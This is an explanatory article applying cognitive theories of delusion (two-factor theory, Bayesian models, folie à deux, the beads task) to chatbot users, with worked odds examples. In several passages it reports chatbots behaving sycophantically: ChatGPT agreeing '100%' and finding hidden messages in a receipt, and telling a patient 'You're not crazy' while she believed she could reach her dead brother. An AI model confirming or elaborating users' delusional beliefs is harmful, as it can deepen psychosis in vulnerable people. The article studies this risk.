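# Which chatbot users and conversations cognitive theories of delusion mark as high risk

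## Delusions, chatbots and confirmatory feedback

A delusion is a belief that a person holds with strong conviction and despite contrary evidence, and that their culture does not share. Delusions occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression and dementia, and sometimes in people with few other symptoms. They have long featured technology, with patients believing that radios, televisions or satellites were speaking to them or controlling them. Unlike those machines, chatbots respond to what a person says. Programs such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which generate text by predicting what should come next, and their replies often agree with the user.

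In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that conversations with chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. Reports of cases followed, and *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviewed the literature on them. An AI-associated delusion is one that forms or worsens during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and very few develop delusions, so it is important to identify which users and conversations are high risk. Three theories of how delusions form and persist suggest different answers.

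### What counts as a delusion

The glossary of the DSM, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, still calls a delusion a false belief. But the fifth edition's description of delusions in schizophrenia no longer mentions falsity and refers only to fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Falsity is a poor test because a delusion can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives the example of a man who has the delusion that his wife is unfaithful when she may in fact be.

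People usually give up an ordinary false belief when they are corrected. Someone who thinks the train leaves at nine, for example, changes her mind when she looks at the timetable. An overvalued idea is harder to shift. It can take over a person's life, but it develops understandably from their history, and under pressure they can usually admit that they might be wrong. A typical example is a man who spends his savings on lawsuits over a real but trivial slight. Conspiracy beliefs can be as rigid as delusions, but they are shared by a community and mostly concern what powerful groups do to the public, whereas delusions more often centre on the believer.

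None of these borders is sharp. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) notes that a genuine delusion can lack certainty, resistance to correction or impossible content, and that these outward features poorly distinguish delusions from overvalued ideas or conspiratorial thinking. Chatbots also blur the cultural criterion, because a user whose belief nobody around him shares may still get regular agreement from a chatbot. The chatbot holds no beliefs, so it cannot share his, but he may feel that it does. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift", in which someone still feels rooted in a common reality while settling into a private one.

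It also helps to distinguish how a delusion forms, how it persists and how strongly the person holds it. For example, a woman with the Capgras delusion might believe that an impostor has replaced her father. Formation concerns why she first accepted this idea, and maintenance concerns why she keeps it even when the man knows things only her father could know. Her conviction can vary from week to week, and some people with Capgras are friendly to the supposed impostor while worrying about the missing relative. An experiment showing that agreeable replies make people surer of an opinion they already had measures conviction, so it is weak evidence about where delusional ideas come from. Formation and maintenance both involve belief evaluation, in which a person checks a belief against other knowledge and evidence and rejects it if it fails.

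### Confirmatory feedback and sycophancy

Confirmatory feedback consists of replies that agree with a user's belief, supply reasons for it or build on it. In one case from the press reports that Augustin and colleagues draw on, Stein-Erik Soelberg asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. Soelberg, a former technology executive, later killed his mother and himself, in August 2025. ChatGPT's reply included "I agree 100%" and claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Elaboration of this kind gives the user new reasons for his belief, fitted to his own life, which he can then treat as findings, whereas agreement alone adds no reasons.

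Emotional mirroring affirms a user's feelings. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a user so furious at a colleague that she could scream, and a chatbot that assures her anyone in her position would feel the same. The reply endorses the intensity of her anger but no factual claim about the colleague. Mirroring could also sustain a frightened user's fear, even if the chatbot stays neutral about the supposed threat.

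Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It produces a good deal of confirmatory feedback, but not all confirmatory feedback is sycophantic, because a reply can also confirm a correct belief. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates the difference with arithmetic. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although it would otherwise have answered 6, that is sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a user who claims 6 is genuine agreement. Praise ("You are fantastic") counts separately, whether or not the claim is correct. The paper mainly argues that agreement and praise are distinct behaviours inside the model, so training a model to stop praising users may not stop it from agreeing with their false claims. The arithmetic test is hard to apply to real conversations about delusional ideas, because there is often no established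 answer to whether a coincidence means something.

Training is a plausible source of sycophancy. Once a model can produce fluent text, people compare pairs of its replies and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to build a reward model, a second program that predicts which reply a person would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes a simplified version of the adjustment step, which draws several candidate answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest reward. If answers that endorse a user's false belief tend to score higher, this selection makes them more common than they were in the original model.

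According to Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, research has shown that human raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a newer analysis of three collections of human preference data, suggests a smaller effect. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the gap varied between collections, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Rater preference is therefore probably only part of the reason chatbots agree with users. Commercial pressure also encourages agreeableness. Nielsen and Osler recount that OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable after public criticism, heard complaints that it was cold, and restored some of the friendliness within weeks.

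### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a reply should change someone's mind depends on how likely the same reply would have been if the belief were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after the evidence.

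Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that a colleague is annoyed with her, which is odds of 1 to 4. He then walks past without greeting her. She estimates that he would do this on 60% of days if he were annoyed and on 20% of days if he were merely busy, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Next she asks a friend, who says he is definitely annoyed. If the friend would have said so whether or not it was true, the answer gives her no new information, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should stay the same. If she instead treats the friend as an independent judge and gives the answer a likelihood ratio of 3, her odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

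### The case of Ms. A

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first detailed accounts from clinical practice. Ms. A was 26 and worked in medicine. She had diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never had psychosis or mania. Her mother had an anxiety disorder, and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. She understood well how language models work and had worked with them, though never with chatbots.

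After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Some of her queries were mundane, but others concerned her brother, a software engineer who had been dead for three years. She asked whether he had created an AI copy of himself and meant her to discover it. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him, gave it more details of his life and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". Some replies warned her that the chatbot could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. Others listed traces of his past presence online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, with which she could build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."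 The message also described a door that had not locked and was waiting for her to knock again in the right rhythm.

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, with rapid speech and racing ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved fully on the third, cariprazine, which she took with clonazepam at night as needed for sleep. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, and bipolar disorder still had to be ruled out.

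Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs, though according to the paper's abstract the patient stopped the antipsychotic herself. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, told it to act as a therapist and talked with it at length about a developing relationship. The service had meanwhile moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, following air travel and little sleep, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital, responded to cariprazine and left without persistent delusions. She described a long-standing tendency to magical thinking and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

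The two episodes suggest different roles for the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs of the first that the chatbot helped the delusion to form. But the search for a brother she was supposed to find appears among her earliest requests, so the logs are better evidence of how the idea strengthened than of where it came from. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which the psychiatrists count as evidence that its role was coincidental. By then she had lost sleep, resumed a stimulant, stopped her antipsychotic and returned to the chatbot, and the effects of these cannot be separated in a single case. Pierre and colleagues regard brief psychotic disorder and mania driven by sleep loss as the most likely diagnoses. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science for its *Diagnostic dilemma*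 that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The press calls cases like this "AI psychosis", but the term is not a diagnosis, and many of the psychiatrists who study these cases dislike it. "Psychosis" is too broad, since most reported cases involve delusions without clear hallucinations or disordered speech. The label is also too narrow to be useful, because it groups schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and short-lived psychoses by the presence of a chatbot when they may need different treatment. Nielsen and Osler add that it can stigmatise people who are merely attached to a chatbot. They also note that machines have figured in delusions since at least 1810, when a London patient, James Tilly Matthews, described an "air loom" that he believed was influencing him.

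The larger objection is that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of a psychiatric episode rather than its cause. Karthik Sarma, who treats patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and co-wrote the report on Ms. A, compares it in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* to the many showers one of his patients takes during manic episodes, which are an early sign of the mania. Chatbot use may also worsen or hasten an episode that was coming anyway. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Nielsen and Osler suspect that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, clinics would be seeing far more of it. That counts against a large effect, but a small one could easily go unnoticed among so many users.

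The label is still useful because it is widely known, prompts doctors to ask about chatbot use, and puts pressure on companies. Au Yeung and colleagues take these benefits seriously but prefer "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon, because it describes a link without asserting a cause.

Asking what the chatbot did in a given case is more useful. In a 2026 article listed by Harvard's Division of Digital Psychiatry, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous distinguish four roles. A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers new symptoms in a previously healthy person, and an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms. It is a coauthor if it helps develop a harmful narrative, as when a chatbot companion encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. It is an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of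 ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous illustrates the amplifier role with a patient who is managing an established illness well until a mock romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. He considers true catalyst cases very rare and hard to prove. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues sorted 28 patients by these roles in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) and found 18 amplifier cases and 3 catalyst cases.

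Whether Ms. A counts as a catalyst case depends on the definition. She had no history of psychosis, so she fits the description Torous gives in the interview, but with three psychiatric diagnoses she was hardly "previously healthy". The distinction between catalyst and amplifier cases also affects the choice of theory. Augustin and colleagues argue that cognitive models of schizophrenia fit amplifier cases, and that catalyst cases have more in common with conspiracy belief or recruitment into a cult. If so, a theory based on studies of psychiatric patients could overlook some of the users at risk.

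According to two-factor theory, a delusion requires both an abnormal experience that suggests the idea and impaired belief evaluation that lets the person accept or keep it. In the aberrant salience account, neutral events or thoughts come to seem unusually important, and the delusion is the person's explanation of why. In predictive processing accounts, the brain revises its beliefs whenever its expectations fail, and delusions arise when it misjudges the reliability of its beliefs or of the signals that contradict them.

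## Two-factor theory: when the check on a belief fails

Two-factor theory grew out of work on delusions that follow brain damage. Its standard example is the Capgras delusion, in which a man might believe that his wife is a stranger who looks like her. The theory explains separately where he got the idea and why he keeps it when his wife, friends and doctors all tell him he is wrong.

### The missing response to a familiar face

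People sweat very slightly more when they see a face they know than when they see a stranger's. The autonomic nervous system produces this response, which researchers measure as a small rise in how well the skin conducts electricity. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay (2011), in *Delusional Belief*, recount a 1997 experiment in which Hadyn Ellis and colleagues showed famous and unknown faces to five people with Capgras, the delusion that someone close to them has been replaced by an impostor. The patients recognised every famous face, but their skin responded no more to those faces than to the unknown ones. Healthy people showed the usual difference, and so did psychiatric patients with other delusions. A later study found that Capgras patients also lacked the usual response to the faces of the relatives they took for impostors.

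Probably, the patient's face recognition and autonomic nervous system both work but are no longer connected. His wife looks right, but his body does not react to her as it used to. That is what would happen if she were a stranger, so "this is not my wife" explains the mismatch well. Philosophers call this abductive inference, or inference to the best explanation. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) argues that it happens outside awareness, because nobody notices their own skin conductance. The man's first conscious thought is that the woman is not his wife. The missing response is the first factor in Capgras, the abnormal data that prompt the idea.

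The missing response cannot be the only cause. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio reported in 1995 that patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also respond no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Yet these patients do not think that impostors have replaced their families. Coltheart and colleagues list similar comparisons for seven delusions. For example, some people whose left arm is paralysed after a stroke insist that it belongs to someone else, but many others with the same paralysis know the arm is their own.

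Something must therefore distinguish the people who become delusional. In the theory, this is the second factor, an impaired ability to evaluate beliefs. The first factor determines what a delusion is about and varies from one delusion to the next, but the second is supposedly common to all of them. Coltheart and his co-authors tentatively link it to damage in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the right frontal lobe.

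The argument from Capgras depends on only four people with ventromedial damage, and the evidence that they correctly identified their relatives is a personal communication from Tranel in 2008. The neuroscientist Philip Corlett has criticised the comparison on several grounds, including that these patients' deficits are broad. If they have lost more than a response to faces, they are a poorer match for people with Capgras. Ryan McKay replied in *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications* (2019) that two-factor theorists had already answered one of Corlett's two main challenges and that Corlett had overstated the other. Corlett (2019) conceded some of this but did not change his mind.

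Hospital records also only partly fit the standard picture. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, searched the records of a north London mental health service and found 34 people with Capgras. About three-quarters also had other delusions, whereas two-factor theorists have mostly studied monothematic delusions, which concern a single theme. Seven of the 34 believed that someone outside their family had been replaced, including one who believed this of the population of Great Britain. A lost response to loved faces does not explain these beliefs. Brain scans showed no excess of damage on the right side, but only seven patients had a scan on record, so this is weak evidence against the proposed location of the second factor.

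AI-associated delusions often concern hidden messages, persecution or a special mission, but Coltheart, Langdon and McKay leave open whether two-factor theory covers delusions of persecution and reference (the belief that ordinary events carry a personal message). They suggest that aberrant salience could be the first factor in delusions of reference. People with several unrelated delusions might have several first factors, or an especially severe second one.

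### Why an impaired check produces only one delusion

Some patients have just one delusion and are otherwise sensible. This is a problem for two-factor theory, because odd ideas occur to everyone, and a patient who could not evaluate beliefs should presumably collect dozens of delusions. The theory's defenders answer that the second factor weakens belief evaluation without abolishing it. Most odd ideas pass quickly, and even a weak check can deal with them. But the man with Capgras lacks the usual response every time he sees his wife, and only a fully working check could keep rejecting the idea that she is an impostor.

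Some evidence for a weakened check comes from A.R., a woman who believed that her left arm, paralysed after a stroke, was her mother's. After an examiner ran ice water into her left ear during a routine balance test, she agreed that the arm was her own, but the delusion was back two hours later. Cold water in the left ear activates the right side of the brain, including parts of the frontal lobe, so the test may have briefly strengthened a system that still partly worked. Talking therapies that help patients examine evidence and consider alternatives can also reduce delusions, which would be hard to explain if patients could not evaluate beliefs at all.

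The same idea explains why some delusions come and go. When a man says his wife is an impostor, his family and doctors argue with him, and if they argue well enough he may give up the belief. They then stop arguing, but the missing response continues, and the delusion returns. This suggests one way a chatbot could make a delusion more likely without persuading anyone. A user who brings it the same odd thought every evening sustains an idea that would otherwise have passed.

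### What exactly fails: Coltheart and McKay

"Impaired belief evaluation" is vague, and Coltheart and colleagues tried to make it precise with Bayes' rule. Suppose the man gives a probability of 1 in 100 to the hypothesis that the woman is a stranger, which is odds of 1 to 99. He would almost certainly have no autonomic response to a stranger (probability 0.999) and would almost never lack one to his wife (0.001). The likelihood ratio is therefore 999:

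1/99 × 999 ≈ 10

The odds are now about 10 to 1 that she is a stranger, and he has reasoned correctly. Coltheart and colleagues conjecture that ventromedial patients briefly reach the same conclusion. Each patient then encounters evidence against it. The woman wears a ring engraved with his wife's initials, she remembers things only his wife could know, and his friends vouch for her. This evidence is much more probable if she is his wife, so the ventromedial patient abandons the idea. The Capgras patient discounts the evidence, and if asked how he tells the two women apart, he may describe physical differences that do not exist.

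A man who is nearly certain that his wife is a stranger has some reason to be surprised by the ring and by what his friends tell him. On the paper's figures, he should have given this evidence a probability of just under 2%. But once he has it, he should take it into account, however unlikely it seemed beforehand. According to Coltheart and colleagues, he is irrational because he refuses to do so.

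In *Delusional Inference*, McKay (2012) accepts that delusions need two factors but thinks this version has the wrong second one. He first questions the prior. A man who sees his wife once a day and gives a 1 in 100 chance to her being an impostor would expect this to happen more than three times a year. If he expects it about once a decade, which is still often, the prior is 0.00027 and the missing response raises the probability to only 21%, so a reasonable man would go on believing she is his wife.

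If the missing response were more striking than these figures suggest, the ventromedial patients would be hard to explain. They still lack the response when their friends start talking, so if its absence were strong enough evidence to outweigh the wife's own word, it should outweigh the friends' words too. Yet there is no evidence that these patients ever believed in an impostor.

McKay's most serious objection is about timing. If a man could not take in new evidence, he could not have taken in the missing response, because that was new evidence too. The second impairment would therefore have to begin after he formed the belief but before anyone talked him out of it. He would also be unable to learn that the government or the weather had changed, and McKay knows of no evidence that deluded patients are so rigid.

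McKay's alternative is a bias towards explanatory adequacy. Someone with this bias favours whatever best explains a striking observation and gives too little weight to how improbable the explanation was beforehand. In the mathematical version, the person moves the prior some way towards an even chance before applying Bayes' rule. With two hypotheses,

adjusted prior = (1 − x) × prior + x × ½

where x is the strength of the bias and zero gives ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If x is only 0.02, the prior of 0.00027 becomes about 0.0103, and the missing response now raises the probability of the stranger hypothesis to 91% instead of 21%. Such a slight bias has so large an effect because the prior was tiny, and the adjustment multiplies it by 38. A hypothesis that began at 1 in 100 would only about double. The bias therefore helps the most far-fetched ideas most, which suits a theory of Capgras.

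On this account, the ventromedial patients need never have believed in an impostor, and the two faults can begin in either order. *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, which reviews the exchange, objects that McKay's alternative still leaves the abnormal data unexplained, although two-factor theorists would use the first factor to explain them. The account has more trouble explaining why the delusion lasts. Someone who overrates explanations of striking evidence should also be swayed by the engraved ring, so the belief must persist largely because the expected response keeps failing to occur. McKay also links the bias to excessive prediction error, the difference between what the brain expected and what it received, and accepts that either factor might be enough on its own, which weakens the original argument for having two.

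### The one-factor objection

Some theorists doubt that people with delusions have impaired reasoning. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that people with delusions explain their experiences much as scientists and everyone else do, and that only the experiences are abnormal. The ventromedial patients appear to refute him, since they have the abnormal data without the delusion. The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who has developed this one-factor view with Paul Noordhof, thinks these patients don't refute it.

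Sullivan-Bissett (2020), in *Unimpaired Abduction to Alien Abduction*, compares delusions with the belief that one has been abducted by aliens. By the lowest estimates, several thousand people believe this. Ten of them took part in an earlier study, and all described waking up paralysed, with odd sensations and a feeling that other creatures were in the room. These are symptoms of sleep paralysis, which many people have without ever thinking of aliens. To explain why some people do, psychologists have looked to ordinary differences, such as a taste for supernatural explanations, rather than searching for a broken belief evaluation system. Sullivan-Bissett would explain Capgras in the same way, with an abnormal experience and a style of reasoning that contributes to the delusion but falls within the normal range.

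Sullivan-Bissett argues that brain damage in some patients does not prove that their reasoning is abnormal, which has to be shown separately. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, add that psychologists treat conspiracy beliefs as normal, although these can be just as rigid as delusions. They distinguish everyday malfunctions, such as miscounting or forgetting to update a background belief, from abnormal ones, and find no good grounds for classing delusions as abnormal.

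Two-factor theorists still have a point: if two people have the same experience and only one becomes deluded, something else must differ between them. *Challenges or misunderstandings?* (Nie, 2019) defends this as a matter of logic. One-factor theorists can agree but deny that the difference is a clinical impairment. Maher also suggested that the experiences may not be the same. On alien abduction, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay come close to Sullivan-Bissett's view, proposing that the second factor is simply a readiness to accept New Age beliefs, without brain damage. If the second factor can be that mild, the dispute is largely about where normal variation ends. Laboratory comparisons of how deluded and healthy people reason can help settle it, provided that the two groups have had similar experiences.

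If delusions require a clinical impairment, the chatbot users at risk are a fairly small group whom a doctor might be able to identify. If ordinary reasoning can lead to delusions, many of the users at risk would pass any test of belief evaluation, and it would be more useful to ask what strange experiences they have had and what they already believe.

### What ten confirming replies do

Coltheart's and McKay's accounts, neither of which is about chatbots, imply quite different things about confirmatory feedback. An invented example illustrates the difference. A man hears a crackling in his bedroom wall and wonders whether his neighbours have hidden a microphone there. Before the noise began, he would have put the odds of this at 1 to 100. He judges the crackling 200 times as likely with a microphone as without one, so the odds rise to 2 to 1. An electrician then opens the wall and finds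 only old wiring. That result is 50 times as likely if there is no microphone, a likelihood ratio of 1/50, so the odds fall to 1 to 25.

Over the next week he describes the noise to a chatbot ten times, and each time it agrees that he may be under surveillance. He gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If he realises that the replies all come from one program working from his own description, he counts them as a single source, and the odds end at 0.06 to 1, a probability of about 6%. If he treats them as ten independent opinions, he multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. The odds then rise to 2.3 to 1, a probability of about 70%, and he believes there is a microphone even though he weighed the electrician's evidence correctly.

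Now suppose that his belief evaluation is impaired and that contrary evidence gets only a tenth of its proper weight. The weight is an exponent on the likelihood ratio, and (1/50)^0.1 is about 0.68, so the electrician's visit lowers the odds only from 2:1 to about 1.35:1. If the ten replies keep their full weight and he counts them separately, the odds reach 78:1, a probability of almost 99%. But if the impairment discounts all later evidence in the same way, the ten replies together count only as much as one reply at full weight, and the odds stay near 2:1.

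| How the man weighs evidence | After the electrician's visit | After ten confirming replies |
|---|---|---|
| Normally, with the replies as one source | 0.04:1 | 0.06:1 |
| Normally, with the replies as ten sources | 0.04:1 | 2.3:1 |
| Contrary evidence at a tenth of its weight, replies as ten sources | 1.35:1 | 78:1 |
| All later evidence at a tenth of its weight, replies as ten sources | 1.35:1 | 2:1 |

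The prediction for chatbots therefore depends on what the second factor is. If it is a selective failure to accept contrary evidence, a chatbot that confirms the belief is very dangerous, because its replies build up and nothing brings the odds back down. If it is a general failure to revise beliefs, the chatbot should change the man's belief as little as the electrician does. Coltheart and colleagues include both ideas in their 2010 account. They write that Capgras patients disregard evidence that their hypothesis cannot explain, which is selective, but they also describe an impairment in revising existing beliefs on new evidence, which sounds general.

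McKay's bias, at the same slight strength as before and applied once to the prior, roughly doubles every figure for the man whose evaluation is otherwise normal. He ends at about 0.12 to 1 if he counts the replies as one source and 4.6 to 1 if he counts them as ten. The bias would raise the odds much more for a wilder idea with a lower prior. It would also make the content of the replies matter more, since a chatbot that explains the crackling in detail gives him the kind of explanation he overrates.

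The man reaches 78 to 1 only if he both discounts the electrician and treats the chatbot's repeated replies as independent. If he discounted the electrician but counted the replies as one source, he would end near 2 to 1. Treating repeated replies as independent is an everyday error of the kind that Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett describe, and chatbots make it easy to commit. Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot messages they studied, and *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports that users typically underestimate it. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever was in the wall, even the first reply's ratio of 1.5 is too high.

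Two-factor theory cannot account for every delusional belief that chatbot users form. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who have no reasoning impairment and still become convinced of false claims.

### Shared delusions and the separation test

Folie à deux, a term from 1877, is a much older example of someone acquiring a delusion through conversation. A "primary" patient already has a delusion, and a "secondary" comes to share it. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* (2010) describes a review of cases published between 1942 and 1993, in which more than 90% of the pairs were married couples, siblings, or parents with their children. Over two-thirds of the pairs were socially isolated. Secondaries are typically suggestible and inclined to follow others.

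A New York custody case shows how another person can build up a belief. A mother and stepfather encouraged two children to believe that their father had abused them in satanic rituals. They talked with the children at length about these supposed memories and helped record them in journals, and the accounts became more elaborate. The court found that the children shared their mother's delusion and gave custody to the father.

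Folie à deux does not fit the Capgras model well, because most secondaries get the idea from another person and need no abnormal data of their own. Langdon (2013), in *Folie à deux and its Lessons for Two‐Factor Theorists*, reanalysed published cases and concluded that two-factor theorists should pay more attention to sources outside the patient. Everybody picks up beliefs from other people, but on her account a secondary is delusional because the belief persists abnormally, even if only until the two people are separated. She suggests that secondaries may have trouble suppressing a belief for long enough to reason for and against it. This difficulty is another candidate for the second factor, and a user who had it would find it hard to question a chatbot's agreement.

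Five cases of folie à deux that ended in homicide support part of this. In each, the primary appeared to be the source of the delusional ideas, and all the patients showed some impairment of belief evaluation, for various apparent reasons. In most cases, isolation had made it harder for them to examine their beliefs critically. Some secondaries gave up the belief quickly, which suggests that they had held it because of their needs or loyalties and had no lasting brain disorder. But five homicides are a small and extreme sample, and investigators looking back at a homicide may too easily see poor judgement in everyone involved.

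Unlike a human primary, a chatbot has no delusion to pass on. The user often brings the idea, as Ms. A did when she asked about her dead brother, and the chatbot repeats it and adds to it. Each can then influence the other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted real chat logs better than one in which chatbots did not affect users.

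Separation is the usual first treatment for folie à deux, and it suggests a test for AI-associated delusions. When the man with the crackling wall stops using the chatbot, he gets no more confirming replies but can still encounter contrary evidence. Suppose a second inspection, as convincing as the first, also finds no microphone. If his evaluation is intact and he had merely overcounted the replies, his odds that there is a microphone fall from 2.3 to 1 to about 0.05 to 1, and he drops the belief. If he gives contrary evidence a tenth of its weight, they fall only from 78 to 1 to about 53 to 1. If he discounts all evidence that heavily, they fall from 2 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. A belief should therefore fade after separation from the chatbot unless belief evaluation is impaired.

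The results of this test would be hard to interpret. A man who stops using the chatbot and then sits at home alone may meet no contrary evidence, so his belief could survive without any impairment. It could also survive because the wall still crackles. If the belief fades, the cause may also be unclear, because people often stop using a chatbot when they enter hospital, where they may also get sleep, company and antipsychotic drugs. All of these could have helped Ms. A. A later review of folie à deux cases from 1993 to 2005 concluded that separation alone was often insufficient and that many secondaries had psychiatric disorders of their own. A fair test would follow people who stop using chatbots while their treatment stays the same, make sure they hear evidence against the belief, and measure their conviction several times over the following weeks.

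### Users and conversations at high risk

On the strict version of the theory, users are at high risk if something keeps suggesting a delusional idea to them and their ability to reject it is weak. The clearest examples are people with dementia, right frontal lobe damage or an existing psychotic illness who also have a recurring strange experience, such as hearing voices or finding that a relative feels unfamiliar. Most of them would be amplifier cases. A person who has a single odd experience and can evaluate beliefs well should be at much lower risk, even if a chatbot agrees with them for an evening.

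Folie à deux suggests that people without brain damage can also keep a borrowed belief for as long as its source remains, if they are isolated or depend heavily on one relationship. A user who talks to a chatbot more than to anyone else may be in a similar position. If New Age beliefs can serve as a second factor, the theory also covers people who already believe in spirits, hidden messages or conscious machines, because a delusional idea would conflict with little else they believe. Ms. A's sleepless nights might have weakened her belief evaluation for a few days, but the theory offers little guidance about such short-lived impairments because it is based mainly on lasting brain damage.

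The riskiest conversations begin with an experience that the user cannot explain. If McKay is right, the danger is greatest when the chatbot offers a far-fetched explanation that fits the experience closely. If the impairment is a selective failure to accept contrary evidence, conversations are dangerous when the user keeps returning to the same idea, especially if they treat each reply as a fresh opinion. Replies that explain away contrary evidence are also dangerous, for example telling the man that an electrician would not recognise a modern microphone. People with Capgras invent such excuses themselves, and a chatbot can supply better ones. But if the impairment affects all new evidence equally, these features should make little difference, and a chatbot that contradicted the man would affect his belief about as little as one that agreed with him.

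## How people with delusions weigh evidence and advice

Two-factor theory leaves open whether people with delusions discount only the evidence against their beliefs or all new evidence, and the danger of an agreeable chatbot depends heavily on which is true. Psychologists have tested how people with delusions reason since the late 1980s, mostly with material unrelated to the delusion, such as coloured beads, short stories or historical dates. Using unrelated material lets them test whether a man who will not give up the idea of a microphone in his wall is also stubborn about other things.

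### Jumping to conclusions

In the beads task, a researcher shows a participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and the other with the reverse. The researcher then hides the jars, says that all the beads will come from one of them, and shows beads one at a time in an order fixed in advance. The participant stops when he feels ready to name the jar. Researchers count the beads he asked for, and usually say he jumped to conclusions if he decided after one or two.

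Stopping early can be reasonable. One red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely, and a second raises this to about 97%. In a harder version, where each jar has 60 beads of one colour and 40 of the other, two red beads make the mostly red jar only 69% likely. The task mainly measures how certain people want to be before they decide.

Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias*, pooled the results of 55 studies. People with psychosis asked for about 1.4 fewer beads before deciding than healthy people. The difference is about half a standard deviation (0.53), so if scores follow a bell curve, roughly 70% of people with psychosis are hastier than the average healthy person. About 48% of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, compared with 29% of healthy people. Because the two groups overlap so much, Dudley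 and colleagues conclude that haste is neither necessary nor sufficient for delusions.

The link between haste and delusions in particular is less clear. Among people with psychosis, those with current delusions asked for only 0.6 fewer beads before deciding than those without, and haste was only weakly related to how severe the delusions were. In *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, McLean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017) compared more narrowly defined groups and found a clearer link. People with schizophrenia but no current delusions were no hastier than healthy people, while people whose delusions came from other illnesses were as hasty as people with schizophrenia who had current delusions.

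Newer evidence weakens the link again. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (Doherty, Weber and colleagues, 2025) combined 42 studies with about 7,600 participants, most of them from the general population. Patients with current delusions were hastier than the general population, but within each group haste had no meaningful relationship with how many delusion-like ideas people reported. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) had already found that 35 delusion-prone people without a psychotic illness were no hastier than 32 others, and were more patient on the easier version of the task. The beads task is therefore a poor guide to which chatbot users without a diagnosis are at risk.

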